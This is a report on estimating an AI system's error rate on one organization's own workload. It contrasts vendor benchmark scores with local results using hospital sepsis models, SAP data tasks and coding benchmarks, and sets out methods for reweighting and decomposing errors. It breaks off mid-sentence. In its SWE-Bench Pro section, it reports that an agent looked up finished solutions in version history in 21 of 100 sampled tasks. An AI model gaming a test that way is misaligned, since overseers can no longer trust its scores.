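# Estimating an AI system's error rate on one organization's own workload

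## What a local error rate is

The local error rate of an AI system is the share of an organization's workload on which the system's output is wrong by the organization's own standard. The workload is all the queries or tasks the organization will give the system over a stated period. An organization choosing a system usually has only a published score, which is an accuracy figure that a developer, a vendor or the makers of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) report for questions from outside the organization. A published score can help the organization pick a system to try, but it does not measure how often that system will be wrong on the organization's own work. Because nobody can check every answer, people check a few hundred and use them to estimate the error rate for the whole workload, much as an opinion poll uses a sample to estimate the views of a population.

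The following sections all use one invented example. An insurer is considering a language-model assistant that answers queries about its policies. The queries are of three kinds: routine questions about coverage, calculations of what a claim will pay, and disputed exclusions, where the customer and insurer disagree over whether a clause rules out the claim.

| Kind of query | Share of traffic | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers per 1,000 queries |
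|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coverage questions | 50% | 2% | 10 |
| Claim calculations | 35% | 8% | 28 |
| Disputed exclusions | 15% | 30% | 45 |
| Whole workload | 100% | 8.3% | 83 |

The true local error rate is therefore 8.3%. The insurer does not know this rate or the rates for the three kinds, but it does know that the vendor publishes 97% accuracy, or 3% error. Even if the vendor counted correctly, an insurer that planned its staffing and complaints budget around 3% would get nearly three times as many wrong answers as it expected, more than half of them in disputed exclusions.

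### Which system, which work, whose standard

A figure like 8.3% has no definite meaning until someone specifies what it measures. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) borrow a remedy from the international guidelines for clinical trials, which is to write down the estimand, the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate, before choosing a method. In their version, the estimand specifies the subject of the evaluation, the population it covers, how evaluators obtain and handle the data, what they measure on each case, and how they combine those measurements. The last two are easy for a local error rate, since graders mark each output right or wrong and the result is the share marked wrong, but the first three take more thought.

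A local error rate describes a whole system, of which the model is one part. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the system to the whole product around it, including the retrieval step that looks up relevant documents, the filters on input and output, and the tools the model can call. The insurer's system consists of the model, its standing instructions (the prompt), the search over policy documents and the claims calculator. The vendor's 97% may have been measured with the same model in a different system.

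For assistants that answer from documents, those surroundings can shift accuracy by several points. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) describes an experiment that held the language model and the retrieval settings constant and changed only how the software cut documents into passages. Answer correctness rose from 70.1% to 78.0%, and the number of queries answered rose from 49 to 65 out of 99. *Comparing Chunking and Embedding Strategies for Turkish RAG Systems* (2026) reports accuracy from 27.6% to 80.0% depending on the embedding model, the component that turns text into numbers so that software can match a query to passages of similar meaning. The low figure came from one unsuitable method, and the other embedding models all scored between 75.8% and 80.0%. A team that picks sensible components should probably expect differences of a few points, which still matter to an insurer whose total error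 is 8.3%.

Researchers disagree more sharply about how much the surrounding software, called the harness, matters for agents, which are systems that work through many steps with tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software tasks in a standardized harness and 55.4% in another. Liu and Han (2026) object in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all such comparisons rest on single runs. They tested seven models in three harnesses and also reran the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they swapped the harness and when they only repeated the run. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference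 of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons.

Liu and Han have better controls, and their result makes the large gaps that Zhang and colleagues collect somewhat less convincing. An organization still needs to test its own combination of model and harness, though. One harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another, which nobody could have predicted from the model's published score. The organization should test the system as it will run it. A new prompt or model version makes it, strictly speaking, a different system with a different local error rate.

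The workload lies in the future, so evaluators have to sample from a stand-in, normally past queries, and decide how far back to go. An insurer that samples only last month's queries may miss the storm season, while a five-year sample will include queries about policies it no longer sells. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of how well past ChatGPT traffic forecasts the misbehavior of new models, describes the same trade-off between covering seasonal variation and matching the traffic the system will meet. Its results lean towards recent traffic, but it notes that changes to the system's instructions during the period make the comparison harder to interpret.

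The organization also has to decide what unit to count. The insurer's 8.3% is a rate per query. If a customer asks three questions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.917³, or about 23%. Both figures are correct, but a manager who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled.

The last part of a local error rate is the standard for what counts as an error. It determines whether an answer is wrong if it states the coverage rule correctly but omits the deductible, and whether "I don't know" is wrong. In the document-splitting experiment above, even the better setup left 34 of 99 queries unanswered, so counting every non-answer as an error would give a very different rate from counting only false statements. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a standard is clear enough if two experts, working independently, would reach the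 same verdict. The guide also describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Anthropic regards this as the better answer, but an airline might disagree, and the standard for the airline's workload should reflect the airline's judgment.

How graders work can also change what the error rate measures. Binette and Reiter describe an evaluation of software that decided which patents came from the same inventor. The annotators corrected the software's own output, which biased them towards leaving it alone. The resulting score measured the distance between the output and a version with the fairly obvious mistakes removed. Binette and Reiter still find that quantity useful, but they say they should have stated it as the target from the start. The insurer would have the same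 problem if its claims experts read the assistant's answer before working out their own.

### Benchmark questions, similar questions and the organization's questions

A vendor's "97% accurate" can refer to two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set.

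Accuracy on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of questions behind that set, can have the same best estimate but different uncertainty. With a fixed set, the evaluator has put every question to the model, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another selection of questions would have given another score. Its confidence intervals, ranges calculated to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples (usually 95%), are therefore wider. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that buyers may therefore find that two models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe of questions.

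Generalizing from the fixed set to the universe also assumes that the questions in the set resemble a random draw from the universe. They usually don't. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling to pick their questions, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. They give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Good results on it do not predict results on larger numbers. An insurer could face the same problem, because its claim calculations use whatever amounts the repair shop wrote on the invoice.

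Even if the vendor had described a universe of insurance questions, drawn from it at random and published a valid interval around 97%, the figure would still be about that universe. The insurer's workload is a third population, with its own policies, customers and proportion of disputed exclusions, which may hardly occur in the vendor's questions. Any such difference between the cases behind a score and the cases the system will handle is called distribution shift, and it comes in several types. The gap can be wider still when the work depends on the organization's own records. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide from hamel.dev, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders, which has to pick the right order and wait for the cancellation to go through before confirming it to the customer. A high score on graduate-level science questions is little evidence that the agent will do this, since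 the benchmark has no connection to the company's order system.

No statistical refinement of the vendor's data closes this gap. The insurer needs observations from its own workload.

### Bias and sampling chance

Even an estimate based on the insurer's own observations can miss the true value through sampling chance or bias, and the insurer can easily spend a lot of money reducing the wrong one.

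Sampling chance is the variation in an estimate that comes from which queries happen to be picked. If the insurer picks 100 queries at random from its workload and grades the answers perfectly, it will find about 8 wrong on average, but 5 or 12 would not be surprising. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate due to sampling chance, is about 2.8 percentage points at 100 queries. Grading 400 queries halves it to about 1.4 points, and a large enough sample makes it as small as anyone likes.

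Bias pushes an estimate in one direction, and grading more queries does not remove it. Suppose the legal department holds the insurer's files on disputed exclusions, and the testing team leaves them out. The team can then draw on only 850 of every 1,000 queries. Of those 850, 38 get wrong answers, so the team's estimate will settle at about 4.5%. With 10,000 graded queries, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4.1% to 4.9%, a narrow range that excludes the true error rate of 8.3%.

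The usual measure of total error puts the two together:

mean squared error = bias² + standard error²

More data shrinks only the second term. The bias here is 3.8 points, and a random sample of about 52 queries has a standard error of the same size. Such a sample is therefore about as accurate, on average, as the team's 10,000 queries.

Something similar happened with American vaccination surveys in 2021, which researchers could later check against official counts of doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A much smaller survey, with about 1,000 responses at a time from a carefully recruited panel, was 4 points off, and its intervals contained the official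 figure in 10 of 11 rounds. At one point the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

Bradley and colleagues explain this with an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample, and σ the spread of the values in the population. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether a case is in the sample and its value. For the insurer, ρ is the correlation between a query being in the test and its answer being wrong. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. The estimate comes out too low if the team leaves out hard queries, which makes ρ negative, and too high if it collects queries from customer complaints, which makes ρ positive. If ρ stays away from zero, the error disappears only as n approaches N, when the team has graded nearly every query. Reweighting the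 sample afterwards may not remove the error. Another large survey, run by the Census Bureau, adjusted for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points.

Grading can also introduce bias. Many organizations use a judge model, a language model that grades another system's outputs, and different judge models give different grades. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that grading more items does not reduce the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. It does narrow the ordinary confidence interval, which therefore misses the true value more and more often. In Messing's applications, standard errors calculated the ordinary way were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. If the insurer's judge model is lenient towards confident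 answers about exclusions, even a random sample of 10,000 queries will give too low an error rate.

### From sample to decision

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a general method for organizations to build assessments around their own objectives. Estimating a local error rate is a narrower task. The insurer draws queries at random from its own records, including disputed exclusions, and runs them through the assistant, set up exactly as it will be for customers. People who know the policies grade the answers, perhaps with a judge model whose errors they measure and correct. The insurer uses the grades to calculate an estimate and a confidence interval. To decide whether the error rate is acceptable, it compares these with its tolerance, the highest local error rate it will accept. It must set this limit before testing so that the result cannot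 influence it. Because the model, the policies and the customers' questions will all change, the insurer then repeats the process with a new sample.

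## How published accuracy has compared with results on local data

The insurer's gap between a published error rate of 3% and a local one of 8.3% is invented, but researchers have measured real gaps in hospitals, company databases and software projects. Most of the local results were worse than the published ones, but the size of the difference varied greatly, and some organizations did better than the vendor's figures. Few of these studies report a simple error rate, so relating their results to the insurer's question takes some explanation.

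### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals can check predictions against their records of what happened to each patient. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, also provides models that predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These are conventional statistical models, not language models, but a hospital considering one, much like the insurer, has a performance figure that the vendor measured somewhere else.

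That figure is usually the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The AUROC only measures how well the model ranks patients. The number of missed cases and false alarms also depends on the score the hospital chooses as the threshold for an alert.

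Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites for the first version of its sepsis model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled later results from outside the company, covering 922,754 cases, and got 0.65. The 11 individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the order can score well in development without giving much warning.

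Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using the scores the model produced while the hospitals were running it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
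|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of all analyzed visits that involved sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

Wong and colleagues describe these results as consistent with Epic's figures, which seems generous because only Oregon falls inside Epic's range. Michigan is slightly below it, and Emory and MetroHealth are clearly above it, so local results can be better than the vendor's.

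The AUROC also understates how much the sites differ. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases than planned, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's. The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of flagged visits involved sepsis there than at Oregon, mainly because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

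Differences between patients probably explain much of the variation. The model did better where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department. That share was 72% at Emory and 39% at Michigan. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay tends to be more complicated and harder to predict. Michigan and Oregon also contributed data only from tertiary centers, which take the most complex referrals.

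Laboratory routines may also matter. The model cannot reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before one was available. This removed about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Michigan's 0.82 therefore covers only about 70% of the sepsis cases its doctors treat. The insurer's missing files on disputed exclusions create a similar problem.

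The AUROC also depends on the time window used to count sepsis cases. The AUROCs in the table are for predicting whether a patient developed sepsis at any later point in the visit. When the researchers counted only sepsis that followed within four hours of each score, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. A hospital comparing its result with the vendor's needs to know which time window the vendor used.

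All four health systems had also fine-tuned the model before switching it on, adjusting its parameters to fit data from their own past patients. Much variation remained even after this tuning. The study cannot show how the unadjusted model would have performed.

A vendor's published accuracy figures can be reliable for one product and poor for another, as Epic's other tools show. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, which warns of patients getting worse, against 0.80 from Epic. The figures were 0.70 and 0.73 for the tool that predicts unplanned readmissions, and 0.62 and 0.77 for the one that predicts missed appointments. The end-of-life index scored 0.76 against Epic's 0.89, but part of that gap seems to come from applying the tool to a narrower group of patients. Two of its three studies covered only cancer patients, and the third, on adults aged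 65 or older, gave 0.82.

### Column labels in company databases

Language models have had much larger drops in accuracy on some company data. In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering* (2025), Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues tested four models on a routine data management task, labeling each column of a table with its meaning from a fixed list. They used two public collections of tables and 100 tables of real customer data from SAP, the German business software company.

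The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For each type of label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (of the columns given the label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the columns that should have the label, the share that were given it), so a model must do well on both to score well. In each cell, the first number is the score when the model was given the table and column names, and the second is the score when it was not.

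| Model | GitTables (public) | SportsTables (public) | SAP customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 / 0.56 | 0.91 / 0.57 | 0.24 / 0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.95 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.38 | 0.10 / 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.02 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.24 is not a fair comparison, because the correct labels in the public tables come from the column names, so a model that sees the names has practically seen the answers. Without the names, GPT-4o still scored much lower on SAP's tables (0.04) than on the public ones (0.56 and 0.57).

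Bodensohn and colleagues then looked for the causes. The median SAP table had 46 columns, compared with 12 and 21 in the two public collections, and scores fell as tables got wider. About 43% of the cells in SAP's tables were empty, but this mattered only when the researchers hid the column headings. With the headings visible, the models did almost as well when every cell was blank, so they were evidently relying on the headings. SAP's headings are abbreviations such as STLNR that mean little to an outsider, and many of the cells hold codes, such as invoice and material numbers, that are also hard to interpret on their own.

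The scores above come from prompts that offered the models only part of SAP's list of possible labels, about as many as a public benchmark would have. When the prompts included all 5,089 labels, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Its score on columns that SAP's customers had added was 0.03.

GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.52 when the researchers gave it the full table but asked about one column at a time. This cost about $54 instead of $4, and the score was still well below the scores on public data.

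Another experiment in the same study shows more clearly how a gap builds up, because it added one difficulty at a time. GPT-4o had to decide whether a payment belonged to an invoice, using data modeled on a real company system. It scored 0.97 on clean records, 0.80 once the records contained typical errors, and 0.64 when one payment could cover several invoices or several payments could cover one invoice. When the invoice details were also spread over several tables, as they are in SAP's software, it scored 0.58. The effect of errors depended heavily on their kind. GPT-4o's score didn't drop when the amount was off by up to ten cents, but it fell to 0.57 when the company name was altered, such as "KL Technologies" for "Kim & Lee Technologies".

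Giving a model the company's documentation doesn't always help. SAP has its own query language, SIGNAL, which looks like the common database language SQL but differs in some details. GPT-4o translated 7% of 200 plain-English requests into correct SIGNAL queries. Three worked examples raised this to 27%, and adding the full documentation lowered it to 20%. The model kept using SQL even when instructed not to. If the insurer's policies use a familiar word in an unusual sense, its assistant could make a similar mistake even when given the policy.

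Newer models have overtaken all the models in the SAP study and would probably score much higher, but the data still has wide tables, codes and undocumented local changes.

In *Mind the Data Gap*, Kayali, Wenz and colleagues found a much smaller gap on the same task at another company. They built a benchmark called Goby from nearly 1,200 tables belonging to an event promotion and marketing business. The F1 score was 0.71 on Goby and 0.89 on VizNet, a public collection. They took the VizNet score from an earlier paper that used the same method. Better models cannot explain the smaller gap, because they used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were older than the models in the SAP study. The data probably expl ​ain it, because Goby's tables describe public events and have columns for addresses, dates and phone numbers, which are far more common on the web than SAP's material codes. The two studies average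 F1 differently, but that is unlikely to account for a difference of this size.

The Goby researchers also nearly eliminated the gap. They had a language model study the tables and arrange the possible labels into a hierarchy, with street address under location, for example. When they put the whole hierarchy in the prompt, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.85, which they conclude is on par with performance on public data. However, the grading for the higher score also accepted some near misses, where the model picked a neighbor of the right label in the hierarchy. A column of cities labeled as postal codes would apparently pass. If the 0.71 was graded more strictly, part of the increase comes from the change in grading.

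Adaptation seems to help newer systems too. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a model that, after further training on Salesforce's own kind of data, was better at calling business software than a version trained only on public and synthetic data. The test used enterprise tasks that people had labeled. An organization that adapts a system this way then has to test it again.

Gaps like Goby's are commonly explained by contamination or distribution shift. In contamination, the model's training data included the public test questions, which inflates the published score. In distribution shift, the local data is unfamiliar to the model. Kayali and colleagues lean towards shift, partly because an earlier test found little change in performance on data of the same kind as the benchmark but produced after the model's training. The organization's local error rate is the same under either explanation,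 but the cause matters when the organization tries to reduce it. Adapting the system can help with unfamiliar data, but it cannot recover accuracy that the model only appeared to have because of an inflated score.

### Public and private code

Contamination is a particular worry in programming, because models train on so much public code. Scale Labs tried to address this in *SWE-Bench Pro* by using both public and private projects. In each task, an agent must fix a bug or add a feature, and it succeeds if its code passes the new tests for that change and breaks none of the old ones. The public set has 731 tasks from open-source projects, and the private set has 276 tasks from 18 startup codebases.

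Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, lists Scale's scores on both sets as of September 2026. The comparison is cleanest for the four models below because they ran in Scale's newer harness on both sets.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | −15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | −10.3 |
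| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 |

All four models did worse on private code, but the private set is small, so its scores have margins of error of about 6 points either way. With the margins of both sets combined, the change in each model's score has a margin of roughly 6 to 7 points. The drops for GPT-5.4 and the two Muse Spark models are larger than chance would easily produce, but the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also moved from fourth place to second, ahead of GPT-5.4, but their intervals on the private set overlap, so the new order could be due to chance too.

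A difference in test setup can easily look like a loss of accuracy on local data, as it does for GPT-5, which is not among these four. GPT-5 is now listed at 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the private one, a gap of 27 points. When Scale Labs compared the two sets in 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 8 points lower on the private one. Scale did not give every agent the same number of steps or the same budget, so most of the 27-point gap probably comes from a public run that allowed more steps or a larger budget.

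Even for the four models with cleaner comparisons, the size of the gap is uncertain if some tasks are faulty or have leaked answers. According to Morph, a user of the harness behind these comparisons reported in March 2026 that agents could look up the finished solution in a project's version history, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in 21 of 100 sampled tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not published which version produced its scores. Morph also lists a report of a task whose written requirement contradicts its test.

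The comparison is also quickly becoming outdated. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 89.9% in a vendor-run test, but it has no score on Scale's private set. Nobody has published the gap between public and private scores on this benchmark for the strongest current models.

Accuracy also varied widely between projects. In the 2025 results, Scale Labs found some projects where every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks and others where some models solved more than 50%. That spread is far wider than the average difference between the public and private sets. Even an exact average for the 18 startups would therefore be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on another company's codebase.

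Published scores are more useful for ranking systems than for predicting their error rates, though local data can change the ranking too. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares rankings from public datasets alone with rankings that also include internal ones. For question answering, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.877, where 1 means identical, but about 41% of the models moved five or more places, and the models near the top were the least stable. Including the public datasets in both rankings raises the correlation, so rankings from public data and internal data alone would probably agree less. The insurer could reasonably use public rankings to shortlist systems, but not to choose between the top few.

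### The 37% figure

A 37% gap between laboratory tests and production is widely cited. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) gives this figure and credits it to a report from Amazon Web Services, but lists the wrong authors for that report.

The 37% figure comes from *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), by Shu, Das and colleagues, which compared two AI systems in the same simulation. The researchers wrote 90 scenarios by hand, in travel, mortgages and software development, and used language models to play the users, simulate the tools and judge the results. On the software scenarios, a team of cooperating agents achieved 90% of the goals and a single agent with all the same tools achieved 53%, a difference of 37 percentage points. Neither system was in production, so this difference is not an estimate of how much accuracy an organization will lose there. Mehta's own experiments,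 on 300 constructed tasks, did not measure a gap between laboratory and production either.

### Predicting the gap at the next organization

Even a sound average would not be much use for this purpose. The 11 outside results for the first Epic sepsis model show why. Patel and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 around their pooled AUROC of 0.65. That interval describes the average across hospitals. A hospital that has not yet tested the model needs to know where its own result might fall, and for that a rough formula is:

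range for the next site = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of sites already measured, s is the standard deviation of their results (how widely they spread around the mean), and t is a multiplier that allows for the small number of sites. With 11 results, s is about 0.063 and t is 2.23, so the range is about 0.50 to 0.79. At the next hospital, the model could do no better than a coin flip, or it could score within Epic's published range. More studies would make the estimate of the average more precise, but s would stay about the same because hospitals would still differ from one another.

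This calculation optimistically treats the 11 results as independent draws from one bell-shaped distribution. Two of them come from the same hospital, and hospitals that publish such studies may not be typical. When Wong and colleagues ran the old and new models side by side at their four health systems, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the top result is outside even the wide range.

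Published gaps are probably not a fair sample of all gaps, either, because a large drop makes a more interesting paper than no drop. The SAP and Goby researchers set out to show that public benchmarks are misleading, and they chose data that made the point. Their work is good evidence that large gaps occur, but weaker evidence of how often they occur.

These studies still give the insurer reason to check queries that depend on internal codes, on records spread over several systems, or on a local meaning of a common term. But the insurer cannot use them to determine whether its own error rate is 3%, 8% or 15%.

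## How a change in the query mix changes the error rate

If the vendor reports its error rate separately for each kind of query, the insurer can recalculate the overall rate for its own mix of queries, which statisticians call reweighting. Suppose the vendor's test contains 80% routine coverage questions, 15% claim calculations and 5% disputed exclusions. The insurer's own traffic is 50%, 35% and 15% respectively, so reweighting raises the error rate from the published 3% to 4.6%. That is closer to the true 8.3% but still far too low, because the vendor's cases differ from the insurer's in more than their mix.

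### Three kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians usually describe a case by its input and its outcome. For the insurer's assistant, the input is a query and the outcome is the right answer to it.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the right answer to each input stays the same. The insurer has covariate shift because disputed exclusions make up 15% of its queries but only 5% of the vendor's test.

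Prevalence shift, also known as label shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose the assistant also flags claims that may be fraudulent. Prevalence shift has occurred if 7% of the claims in the vendor's test were fraudulent but only 2% of the insurer's are, and fraud looks the same in both.

In concept shift, the same input has a different right answer in the organization's workload than in the test. For example, a customer asks an insurer's assistant whether the policy covers damage from a blocked drain. The policies in the vendor's test might exclude this damage as flooding, while the insurer's policies cover it. An assistant that always gives the more common answer, that the damage is excluded, would be right in the vendor's test but wrong at the insurer.

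These changes usually occur together. For example, more fraud also changes the mix of inputs, because fraudulent claims differ from honest ones. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) introduces software that tests for each change separately and measures them all in a comparable way. The line between covariate shift and concept shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input includes the policy wording as well as the customer's question, the vendor and the insurer in the drain example have different inputs, so the difference between them is covariate shift.

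Reweighting corrects only for the mix, so it works best when covariate shift is the main problem, which is often not the case for data in tables. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that the most common change was in the relationship between input and outcome. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to tables often lacking variables that affect the outcome. In image recognition, people tend to label the same picture the same way everywhere, so most shifts are in the mix of pictures. Neither work is about assistants that answer questions, but insurance queries probably resemble tables, because the right answer often depends on something the customer didn't mention, such as when the policy started.

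### Splitting the gap into two parts

The insurer's three kinds of query are strata, which are non-overlapping groups that together make up the whole workload. The overall error rate is the sum, over all strata, of each stratum's share of the queries times its error rate:

overall error rate = Σ (share × error rate)

The overall error rate can rise even when the assistant has not changed. Each percentage point of the insurer's traffic that moves from routine questions to disputed exclusions raises the rate by 0.28 percentage points, so a ten-point move would raise it from 8.3% to 11.1%.

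| Kind of query | Vendor's share | Vendor's error rate | Insurer's share | Insurer's true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coverage questions | 80% | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| Claim calculations | 15% | 6% | 35% | 8% |
| Disputed exclusions | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Overall | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 8.3% |

To get from 3.0% to 8.3%, the insurer can change the mix first and the error rates afterwards:

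- Vendor's mix, vendor's error rates: 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.05 × 10% = 3.0%
- Insurer's mix, vendor's error rates: 0.50 × 2% + 0.35 × 6% + 0.15 × 10% = 4.6%
- Insurer's mix, insurer's error rates: 0.50 × 2% + 0.35 × 8% + 0.15 × 30% = 8.3%

The change of mix adds 1.6 points, and the higher error rates within strata add 3.7, of which disputed exclusions account for 3.0. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average performance in the same order, then searches for subgroups with an especially large drop, since the average can be acceptable even when performance on one subgroup is very poor.

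The size of each part depends on which change is made first. If the insurer changes the error rates first and keeps the vendor's mix, the total goes from 3.0% to 4.3%, and the change of mix then adds the remaining 4.0 points. The change of mix adds more in this order because the extra disputed exclusions have an error rate of 30% instead of 10%.

Demographers have the same problem when they divide the difference between two countries' death rates into a part due to the populations' ages and a part due to the death rate at each age. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* describes a method that leaves no interaction term, meaning no part attributed to both causes jointly. With two causes, the method amounts to averaging the results of changing them in each order.

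Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in error rate into three steps by using a third query mix, which gives an input a large weight only if it is common in both the original and new mixes. They move from the original mix to this shared one, replace the original error rates with the new ones there, and then move to the new mix. They use the shared mix because two error rates for the same input can be compared only where both datasets contain that input.

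| Method | Points due to mix | Points due to error rates within strata |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Change the error rates first | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Average the two orders | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Go through a shared mix | 3.2 | 2.1 |

All four splits are arithmetically correct, and the two simple orders are useful for different practical questions. Before testing, the insurer knows only the vendor's error rates, so it can account for only 1.6 points by reweighting them. After testing, it might want to know how much the assistant's error rate would fall if staff handled most disputed exclusions. If that left the assistant with the vendor's mix, the rate would fall by 4.0 points, from 8.3% to 4.3%.

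The split also depends on how finely the insurer divides its queries. Suppose the assistant gets 5% of disputes about a single clause wrong and 45% of disputes about several clauses, at the vendor and the insurer alike. If one in eight of the vendor's disputes and five in eight of the insurer's involve several clauses, the error rate for disputed exclusions is 10% at the vendor and 30% at the insurer. The difference within that stratum would then also be due to mix, and reweighting with four strata would give 7.6%. The insurer could hardly rely on that figure, though, because in a test with 1,000 questions, 50 of them about disputed exclusions, only about six would involve several clauses.

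Cai and colleagues show how a missing variable can create such a gap. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had withheld education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland, so people with identical inputs to the model had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was 70% accurate in Maryland. The number of clauses in a dispute could be such a variable for the insurer.

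### Importance weighting and effective sample size

If the insurer has the vendor's result for each test question, it can do the reweighting one question at a time. It gives each question a weight equal to its stratum's share of the insurer's queries divided by that stratum's share of the test. Here the weights are 50/80 = 0.625 for routine questions, 35/15 = 2.33 for claim calculations and 15/5 = 3 for disputed exclusions. The estimate is then

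estimated error rate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. This method is called importance weighting, and with the vendor's numbers it gives the same 4.6%.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to adjust benchmark scores to the conditions in which an organization will use a model. The formula assumes that the model is as accurate on each type of question in use as it is on the benchmark, and that the benchmark contains every type that will occur. Neither assumption depends on the benchmark's size. The first is false for the insurer, because the error rate on disputed exclusions is 10% at the vendor and 30% locally.

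Even when both assumptions hold, unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted questions that would give roughly the same precision:

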